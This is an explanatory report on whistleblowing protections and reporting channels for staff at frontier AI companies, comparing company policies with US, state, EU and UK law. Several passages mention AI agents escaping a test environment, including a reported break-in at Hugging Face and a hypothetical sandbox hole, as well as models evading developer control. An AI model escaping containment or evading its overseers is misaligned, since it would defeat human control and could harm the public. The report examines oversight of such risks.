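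This could be quicker than OpenAI's process because the report goes straight to a senior person who understands the test. But that person may also have let the launch go ahead without it. In the 2025 version of the framework, the officer's duties included both approving launches and receiving reports of noncompliance.

Anthropic released a revised policy to its staff in February 2026 and published it in March. The policy added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might violate the framework. Asking informally would suit an engineer who notices a missing test, since there may be an innocent explanation, such as a replacement that nobody mentioned. Anthropic also has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

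A channel for reporting breaches of the framework covers fewer concerns when the company removes commitments from the framework. In the same month as the revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if safety procedures could not keep up. An employee who thinks the company should pause can still say so, but can no longer report the failure to pause as a breach of that commitment.

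In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed a small version of the engineer's problem. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its framework, and some of them had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing testers. That reason is sensible, and a more secretive company would not have mentioned a three-day delay. But an engineer who had reported the delay would have seen the company respond partly by relaxing the rule.

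### Companies that keep their policies private

Outsiders can't tell how Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would handle the engineer's report, because none of the three had published its whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked xAI why it kept its policy private. xAI answered that the policy applied only to its own employees. That is a weak reason, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that also apply mainly to their own employees.

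The evidence about Google is limited. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for companies to publish their policies, cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee who opposed a contract with the Pentagon recalls sending a proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, where it lay "unattended until Google signed a deal". This is one person's account, and it concerns military use rather than a skipped test, but it suggests that even reaching the chief executive may achieve little if nobody has to answer by a set date.

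The table compares OpenAI's policy of January 2026 with AIWI's summary of Anthropic's policy of December 2025, before the revision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Not public, though xAI says its policy applies only to its employees |
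| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Not public |
| Route to the board | Compliance may pass a report on | The summary gives none; reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or the president | Not public |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes | At most a general statement |
| Outside recipient | Any relevant government authority, without telling OpenAI first | The summary gives none | Not public |
| Published statistics | None | No regular figures | None |

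### What "A Right to Warn" asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of June 2024, asked for more than either published policy provides. Its signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", a line quoted by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

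1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those three recipients, as long as they protect trade secrets.
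4. It will not retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | Mostly met since 2024, except in mutual agreements | Mostly met since 2024, except in mutual agreements | No known commitment |
| 2. Anonymous process with three recipients | Partly met: reports go to Compliance | Partly met: reports go to an executive | No known commitment |
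| 3. Open criticism | Partly met: staff may go to authorities, but secrecy terms limit what they can tell the public | Partly met: current researchers have warned the public under their own names | No known commitment |
| 4. Protection for disclosure as a last resort | Not met | No known commitment | No known commitment |

The second principle would help the engineer most, because no single manager could suppress a report that reached the board, a regulator and an outside expert body at the same time. An OpenAI employee can contact a regulator separately, but the Integrity Line itself sends reports only to Compliance. Former employees have an explicit right to use the process only where European Union law requires it.

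OpenAI comes closest to rejecting the fourth principle outright. Its policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cited the technology's implications for national security. The company's worry is reasonable, because an employee who decides alone that every other process has failed might publish details that help a thief or a hostile government, and nobody could take them back.

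The signatories partly accepted this argument. They agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. A company that objects to the fourth principle could therefore make it matter much less by adopting the second.

OpenAI already acknowledges something close to the fourth principle in an appendix to its policy, which explains that EU law may protect employees who go public after they have reported a concern and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. An engineer in Dublin may therefore have a protection that the policy does not offer an engineer in San Francisco.

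### What outside assessments have found

Several groups outside the companies have tried to assess these systems. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for risk governance, which includes a company's risk culture, was 20 per cent. A company that adopted the best governance practices of all its peers would have scored 75 per cent, so a much higher score was achievable.

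These scores measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The finding that matters most to the engineer is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and leave unclear who has the final say. If a framework requires a test only "as appropriate", the engineer can't show that anyone has broken the requirement.

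The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies partly on a survey of the companies. From the November 2025 answers, the institute recorded a public whistleblowing policy at OpenAI and a private one at Anthropic, which published its policy the next month. The survey can reveal details that a policy omits. According to the institute, OpenAI used it to explain its technical protections for confidentiality. But the companies are describing themselves, and their staff are best placed to correct those descriptions.

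In July 2025, AIWI started a campaign calling on companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 signatories joined. The campaign rates companies only on openness. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its policy, and Level 2 by also publishing evidence of how well its system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, and how many people left the company after reporting a concern. No AI company had reached Level 2 when AIWI assessed them. A year without reports could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the system, so such figures would need careful interpretation.

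AIWI has also assessed the content of OpenAI's policy, with help from whistleblowing scholars and lawyers. It sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the three-page version of October 2024. By AIWI's preliminary count, the 2026 version at least partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations, so the changes can't all be credited to AIWI's campaign.

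The remaining gaps would affect the engineer directly. AIWI found no way for someone who disagrees with the outcome to appeal or to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. It also found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, and nothing that made the promise not to retaliate legally binding beyond what the law already requires.

AIWI's interviews and anonymous survey of insiders suggest that many staff at AI companies do not know or understand their reporting systems. One respondent expected that using the official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no sample size, so it is unclear how many employees distrust the channels.

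Some staff have taken their concerns to one another instead. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, researchers at several companies talked in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some had formed a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as a project to create stronger safeguards. Colleagues can tell a worried engineer whether others have noticed the same problem. However, OpenAI's policy lists the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct, so an employee trying to get the company to run a test its own rules require might break the policy by discussing the missing test in an encrypted chat.

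### Internal auditors and outside experts

One proposed fix is an internal audit team that reports to the board, rather than to the managers it audits, and checks whether the company follows its own rules. Before each launch, auditors could compare the tests the company's framework requires with those staff have completed, and find any that are missing without anybody having to complain. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit.

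Auditors can confirm that a test took place much more easily than they can judge its quality. They might have approved the single week of testing for GPT-4o, since the team completed the tests. They also work for the company, and the board could ignore them if it wants the launch as much as the managers do.

Employees can also seek advice before reporting a concern. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders anonymously put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. An engineer who believes the company has left out a test, for example, could ask whether leaving out that kind of test is normally dangerous. The answer might show that a report is unnecessary or give the engineer the confidence to make one. But the expert cannot see the model or the company's records, and neither of them may know if the company has replaced the test with a better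 one.

### Outside reviewers and the staff who talk to them

Outside reviewers could do the auditors' work more independently, provided the company does not just pick friendly ones. Anthropic took a step towards this in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The reports explain the company's decisions about whether to continue developing and releasing its models. They come out every three to six months, so a review could easily arrive too late to affect a launch ten days away.

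In September 2026 the leading American AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator (Koch 2026). In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, and two co-authors argue that a voluntary system lets each company share what it wants and hide the rest.

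Outside reviewers depend on employees to tell them where to look, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers two days after the accord may discourage employees from doing so. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing any intellectual property.

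Jasmine Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, a case that did not directly involve outsiders. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had failed to get the IT department to remove that access. By her account, she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, considers the stated reasons weak, but also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals resulted from a leak investigation. OpenAI has not published its evidence.

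That leaves staff who deal with evaluators unsure what they may safely say. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, but an outside review depends on staff disclosing information to a third party. OpenAI could remove much of this risk by agreeing with each evaluator in advance which records and subjects staff may discuss, and giving those staff a written copy. The engineer would then know, before telling a reviewer about the missing test, whether doing so was a firing offence.

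## Which warnings the law protects

A company's promise not to retaliate protects employees better if a court will enforce it. In the United States, whether a court will do so depends mostly on what the employee reported. Most laws for private-sector workers protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what AI staff fear is legal.

Suppose an engineer finds a hole in a closed test environment that could let the agents being tested reach the internet. The company hasn't broken any law, and the hole hasn't harmed anyone yet. The engineer could tell the employer, a regulator or a newspaper, and the legal risk differs for each.

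Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who saw the danger before the Hugging Face break-in and reported it to a government body. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected that person, since the United States has no general whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even when no law has been broken, but it covers only government employees.

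Courts have been interpreting that phrase for decades. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep people safe, and the government later dismissed her. In 2008 a federal appeals court said that judges in such cases should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. She eventually won her job back. A warning that AI may kill everyone within a decade is very strong on severity but weaker on likelihood and timing. The engineer's warning is stronger on those two points, because agents could use the hole in the next test.

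The Act could protect Chambers even though she had spoken to a newspaper, because it covers almost any disclosure that no law or secrecy order forbids. Neither California's new AI law nor the main federal bill for AI staff covers disclosures as broadly.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company may not punish a covered employee, or use a contract to silence one, for reporting either of two things:

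1. The company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
2. The company has broken the part of SB 53 that regulates frontier AI.

In both cases the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" it, so an honest and sensible mistake doesn't remove the protection.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

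Agents that escape from a test environment fit the last description well, but the harm threshold is harder to meet. The break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone and presumably cost far less than $1 billion, so it would not reach the threshold alone. But the engineer only needs reasonable cause to believe that a future escape could be much worse, and SB 53 doesn't define how probable a risk must be to count as material. If the engineer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that escaped agents would shut down a hospital network, lawyers could disagree about whether that risk is material.

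California's threshold excludes harms that build up slowly. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides, one at a time, no single incident would have more than 50 victims. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal standard of substantial and specific danger, which has no minimum number of deaths. California's threshold keeps courts out of ordinary product safety disputes, but employees have to estimate casualties before they know whether they can safely speak.

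SB 53 also covers few people. A covered employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by loss of control over a model. A safety tester clearly qualifies. The engineer probably does if securing the test environment is part of the job, but may not if they only use it to develop products. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training models, might not have qualified either. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

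### When a company's own rules become law

The second kind of report is easier to make. SB 53 requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who reports that such a company skipped a test its framework requires is reporting a violation of law, and doesn't need to show that 50 people might die. Staff who aren't covered employees can report it too, because SB 53 leaves intact California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a violation.

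How much this helps depends on what the company wrote, since staff can't report a breach of a commitment that is vague or that the company has dropped. But the company can't weaken its framework in secret, because SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If executives knew about the hole but told the public that agents could not get out, the engineer could report that statement even if the hole itself was legal.

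The penalties are small. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

### Whom employees may tell in California, and what a court can do

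SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list omits newspapers and outside evaluators such as METR, so the law would not clearly protect a researcher whom a company dismissed for what they told an evaluator. It also omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must report serious incidents there, so an employee would be safer going to the Attorney General.

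Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. OpenAI's published policy says only that its Compliance team may alert the board's committee, so the law guarantees directors information that the policy does not. But a director might not see the engineer's report for three months, long after the agents had run in the faulty environment.

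An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee first has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. A company that dismissed a critic over a minor leak would struggle to prove this if it had not punished uncritical colleagues for similar leaks.

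Courts can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and they must consider whether the retaliation might frighten other staff. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. But SB 53 doesn't forbid private arbitration, so an employee who signed an arbitration agreement could still have to fight over where the case is heard.

The public has no official count of how often employees have used the law. Their reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, and the Attorney General's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

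### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, or S. 1792, would protect people who report any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI

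William Saunders' complaint that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 fits the third category. The engineer's security hole belongs in the second, because it would let AI agents escape rather than let a thief in.

The second covers a failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. It may therefore not protect the engineer who first tells a manager about the hole, because the company may not yet have had a chance to respond. A court could decide that leaving the hole there was already a failure, or that the engineer reasonably believed it was, but clearer wording would remove the doubt.

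The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a manager, a colleague with power to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress. They would get no protection for telling a newspaper.

Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department first. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, they could go to federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

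It is unclear how much double back pay would be worth at an AI company, because the bill doesn't mention equity. Business Insider described an OpenAI employee with a $300,000 salary and units worth about $500,000 a year. If a court counted only salary, that employee would receive $600,000 in double back pay for a year out of work, which is less than the $800,000 lost. If it also counted the units, the figure would be $1.6 million. Other compensation might make up a shortfall.

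Whistleblowers may also have less time to act than the six years described in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). That limit applies to lawsuits, which can come only after a complaint to the Labor Department. The bill takes its procedure for those complaints from an aviation whistleblower law that allows 90 days to file.

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, no contract could take these rights away, including an agreement to go to arbitration first. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) gives AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement, in which former staff gave up retaliation claims and accepted arbitration, could not have blocked a claim under the bill.

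### Why the bill has not passed

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would lead a matching bill in the House. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, reports that 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, whose health and labor committee has jurisdiction, to support Grassley's bill. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), a tracker last updated in June, listed no action after the bill was referred to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

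That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September Grassley also tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The attempt failed, since Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. No published account seems to name a senator who objected.

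Negotiations on the defence bill were continuing on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither measure passes before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again in the next one, when Democrats will control both houses. The new members will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and wants federal whistleblower protections for AI staff, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The whistleblower bill has a reasonable chance because both parties support it, although it had the same support in 2025 and did not pass.

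The nearest public objection was to a different bill. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill to require emergency off switches for AI. He argued that an open-ended rule could affect everything from search engines to medical software, and that Congress should understand the technology first.

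The complaint about breadth is also partly valid against Grassley's bill, which covers any employer, not just frontier AI companies, and any violation of federal law "related to" the use of AI. A bank clerk could claim its protection for a complaint that had little to do with dangerous AI. Companies could also object that they might have to prove a dismissal was legitimate whenever the employee had filed a safety report first. These are real burdens, but a company with decent records should be able to manage them. The objection about trade secrets is weaker, because the bill protects disclosures only to the employer and the government.

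Supporters worry instead that the bill would do too little. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far but think it doesn't address all the pressures on insiders. Legal 500 notes that the bill offers no financial reward for reporting. Unlike SB 53, it also doesn't require companies to set up an anonymous channel.

### Larger federal bills that could override California

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Sayidali and colleagues welcome its whistleblower protections, but with more reservations than they have about Grassley's. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. Its rules for the most powerful systems are now in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

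The FRONTIER Act would require frontier AI companies to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept outside audits. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Even under Grassley's bill, these duties would matter to whistleblowers because they would create new violations for employees to report. For example, a hole in a test environment might be legal now but breach a risk plan that federal law required.

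The larger bills could also weaken the protections California employees already have. The June draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models for at least three years, and Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. If Congress overrode the part of California's SB 53 that regulates companies but left the part that protects employees, staff could still report a catastrophic danger, but a company that ignored its own safety framework would no longer be breaking state law. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to override only weaker state rules.

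### New York and Illinois

According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, and New York is the exception. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless they reasonably fear an imminent and serious danger to the public.

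Illinois now offers protection similar to New York's. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to a supervisor or a government agency. Neither state requires the danger to involve AI or threaten a particular number of people, so the engineer would have a simpler case in Manhattan or Chicago than in San Francisco, where most of the companies' staff work.

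### Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and none of them can sign away its protections. If a worker reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected.

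The directive requires a suspected breach but defines "breach" broadly, to include practices that defeat the purpose of a rule and breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to secure those models properly. An unsafe test environment might breach one of these duties, so the engineer could have more to report in Dublin than in San Francisco.

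Europe also protects some disclosures to the press. A worker can go public if the authorities have not acted in time, or if the worker has reasonable grounds to believe the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

In November 2025 the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously and exchange messages with officials afterwards. An engineer in California could send a report, but would probably struggle to use European law against an American employer that retaliated.

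Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if nobody has broken a law. It can also protect a disclosure to a newspaper, usually after the worker has told the employer. For that protection, the worker must not be acting for personal gain, and a tribunal must find the disclosure reasonable.

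### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's American employees gained the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 when the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Act bars a listed company from punishing staff for reporting what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud, or a violation of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can report to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. An earlier agreement to use arbitration does not bind them if they bring a claim under the Act.

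Some securities law applied before the listing. A private company may not deceive people who buy its shares, and SEC rules forbid using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the agency. That is why whistleblowers could complain to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts in 2024. But a listed company must make regular public statements about its business and risks, so its staff have many more statements to compare with what they see at work.

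Suppose Anthropic told investors that it tests dangerous models in environments cut off from the internet, and the engineer knew about the hole. The engineer could then report that the company had misled investors, as well as reporting the danger. A company's warning about risks can also mislead investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had warned them that security failures might happen but had not disclosed one it had already found.

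This route has clear limits. If Anthropic's filings said that its safeguards might fail, and nobody knew that they had failed, an employee's forecast of catastrophe would not contradict them. A false statement must also matter to a reasonable investor. SB 53, by contrast, expressly excludes a fall in share value from the damage that counts towards a catastrophe.

The SEC pays whistleblowers who report to it between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. If it collected $50 million, the whistleblower would receive between $5 million and $15 million, enough to compensate many people for lost equity. The Dodd-Frank Act also entitles people who report to the SEC to double back pay if their employer retaliates. Employees who tell only a manager have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which does not double back pay.

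The listing gives ordinary shareholders information but little control. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders who disliked what a whistleblower revealed could sell or sue, but not vote the leadership out.

Alphabet and Meta were already publicly traded, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June. OpenAI, where most of the documented complaints come from, was still private that autumn.

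### The engineer's report under each law

The table shows how these laws apply to the engineer, who knows of no broken rule or false statement. Each row gives the result if the engineer works where that law applies.

| Law | Telling the employer | Telling a regulator | Telling a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected if the engineer is a covered employee and the danger could be catastrophic | Same, for the Attorney General or a federal authority | Not protected |
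| California's general law | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| New York | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Same, usually after telling the employer | Not protected |
| Illinois | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Same | Not protected |
| S. 1792 (not yet law) | Probably protected | Probably protected | Not protected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, for listed companies | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
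| EU directive | Protected only if the engineer reasonably suspects a breach | Same | Same, and only in special circumstances |
| United Kingdom | Protected | Protected if the government has listed that regulator for such concerns | Sometimes protected |

Several of these answers would change if the engineer found a broken rule. If the safety framework required sealed test environments, or the company had told investors that it used them, the same hole would become a reportable violation under California's general law or Sarbanes-Oxley. A good lawyer would read the company's published promises before the engineer reported anything. This favours people who can afford a lawyer, and people whose worry is specific enough to check against a document.

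The law would not protect an engineer in California who went to a newspaper, even if the company had broken a rule. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers the state ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing auditors who had taken their concerns to a reporter. The insider warnings that reached the most people, including Coxon's posts and *A Right to Warn*, also went straight to the public.

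## What whistleblowing has achieved in other industries

Too few people have blown the whistle on AI companies to show whether it usually does any good, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Economists have studied thousands of cases of fraud and unsafe work, and official inquiries have reconstructed a few disasters that employees had warned about.

### Who exposes fraud, and what it pays

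In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, drawn from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news items per case to find out who first exposed it. The company's own management revealed about 30 per cent, often after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 cases, employees exposed 17 per cent, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

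The researchers credited the discovery of Enron's fraud to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. They may also have missed employees who secretly tipped off reporters, so the 17 per cent figure is probably too low.

Money seems to matter a great deal in whether employees expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, a person who exposes the fraud can collect 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The law is especially useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry and 14 per cent elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues found that neither heavy regulation nor flatter management explained the gap. But the whole sample contained only 27 employee whistleblowers, so the health care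 figure is based on very few people.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a much larger sample of more than 5,000 lawsuits filed under the same Act between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals-court rulings had made whistleblowing more profitable in some parts of the country, and the paper compares those areas with the rest before and after each ruling. Higher rewards brought 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. The government also spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average allegation, and slightly more cases ended in a settlement, so the extra lawsuits were not mostly worthless. Employees were no less likely to tell their employer first, although opponents of rewards had feared they would be.

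Whistleblowers still suffered for speaking up. According to their lawsuits, companies opened an internal investigation in only 6 per cent of cases and fired the whistleblower in more than a third. Judging by the neighbourhoods they later lived in, their incomes were $5,500 to $6,500 a year below those of similar colleagues. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of that loss. For an OpenAI employee with units worth $500,000 a year, the same reward would replace less than four months' worth of units.

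### What companies do after an allegation

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, studied how companies behaved after employees accused them. According to Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, he followed 317 large listed companies whose employees had complained of retaliation between 2003 and 2010 to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, which also handles retaliation cases. Compared with similar companies, the accused ones misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. Wilde thinks managers became careful because they expected closer scrutiny from regulators.

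That is plausible, but employees may be most likely to complain when a company's accounting is at its worst, and some of those companies would have improved anyway. Comparing them with similar companies only partly solves this problem. The same problem affects *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), which links whistleblowers' involvement to larger fines and longer prison sentences. Whistleblowers may strengthen the cases, or they may come forward mainly when the fraud is flagrant.

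Reports that stay inside a company are harder to study, because companies rarely share them. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, obtained nearly two million such reports from over 1,000 listed American companies. They found that a high number of reports did not necessarily mean a company was in trouble. NAVEX Global (2018), a hotline provider, published figures showing that companies whose use of internal reporting systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

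NAVEX, whose tool Anthropic has used, sells hotlines, so it has a commercial interest in that result. Companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable, and good management may explain both their busy hotlines and their few lawsuits. But the finding is a good reason to distrust a company that boasts of receiving no reports. Some executives told the researchers they aimed for zero reports, and a company can easily achieve that by not telling staff about the hotline.

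These studies mostly follow the accused company, while a race also depends on what its rivals do. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) is a rare exception. It found that the first leak of customer data from a tax-haven bank caused a sudden flight of deposits from tax havens generally, and that investors marked down other banks they knew had helped people evade tax. Those banks' customers feared being named in the next leak. AI companies' customers have no comparable reason to leave when a safety lapse at a rival becomes public.

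### Workplace safety

Fraud is an awkward comparison for AI because the harm from fraud is mostly financial, and a court can order a company to pay the money back. Some newer studies deal with injuries.

From the 1970s, courts in one American state after another forbade employers to fire people for claiming compensation after an injury, and later for whistleblowing. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, used the different dates to compare states that had changed their rules with states that had not. In a 2022 version of the study, Johnson and colleagues estimated that the changes reduced workplace injury and illness rates by 11 to 13 per cent. They could not separate the effect of whistleblowers from that of injured workers who felt safe to file a claim. Protections that state legislatures passed worked only when the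 penalties were large enough, and a penalty that deters a factory owner may not deter an AI company worth a trillion dollars.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more safety complaints when unemployment benefits rose, and that regulators then recorded more violations. The higher benefits made losing a job less costly but gave employees no new right to speak.

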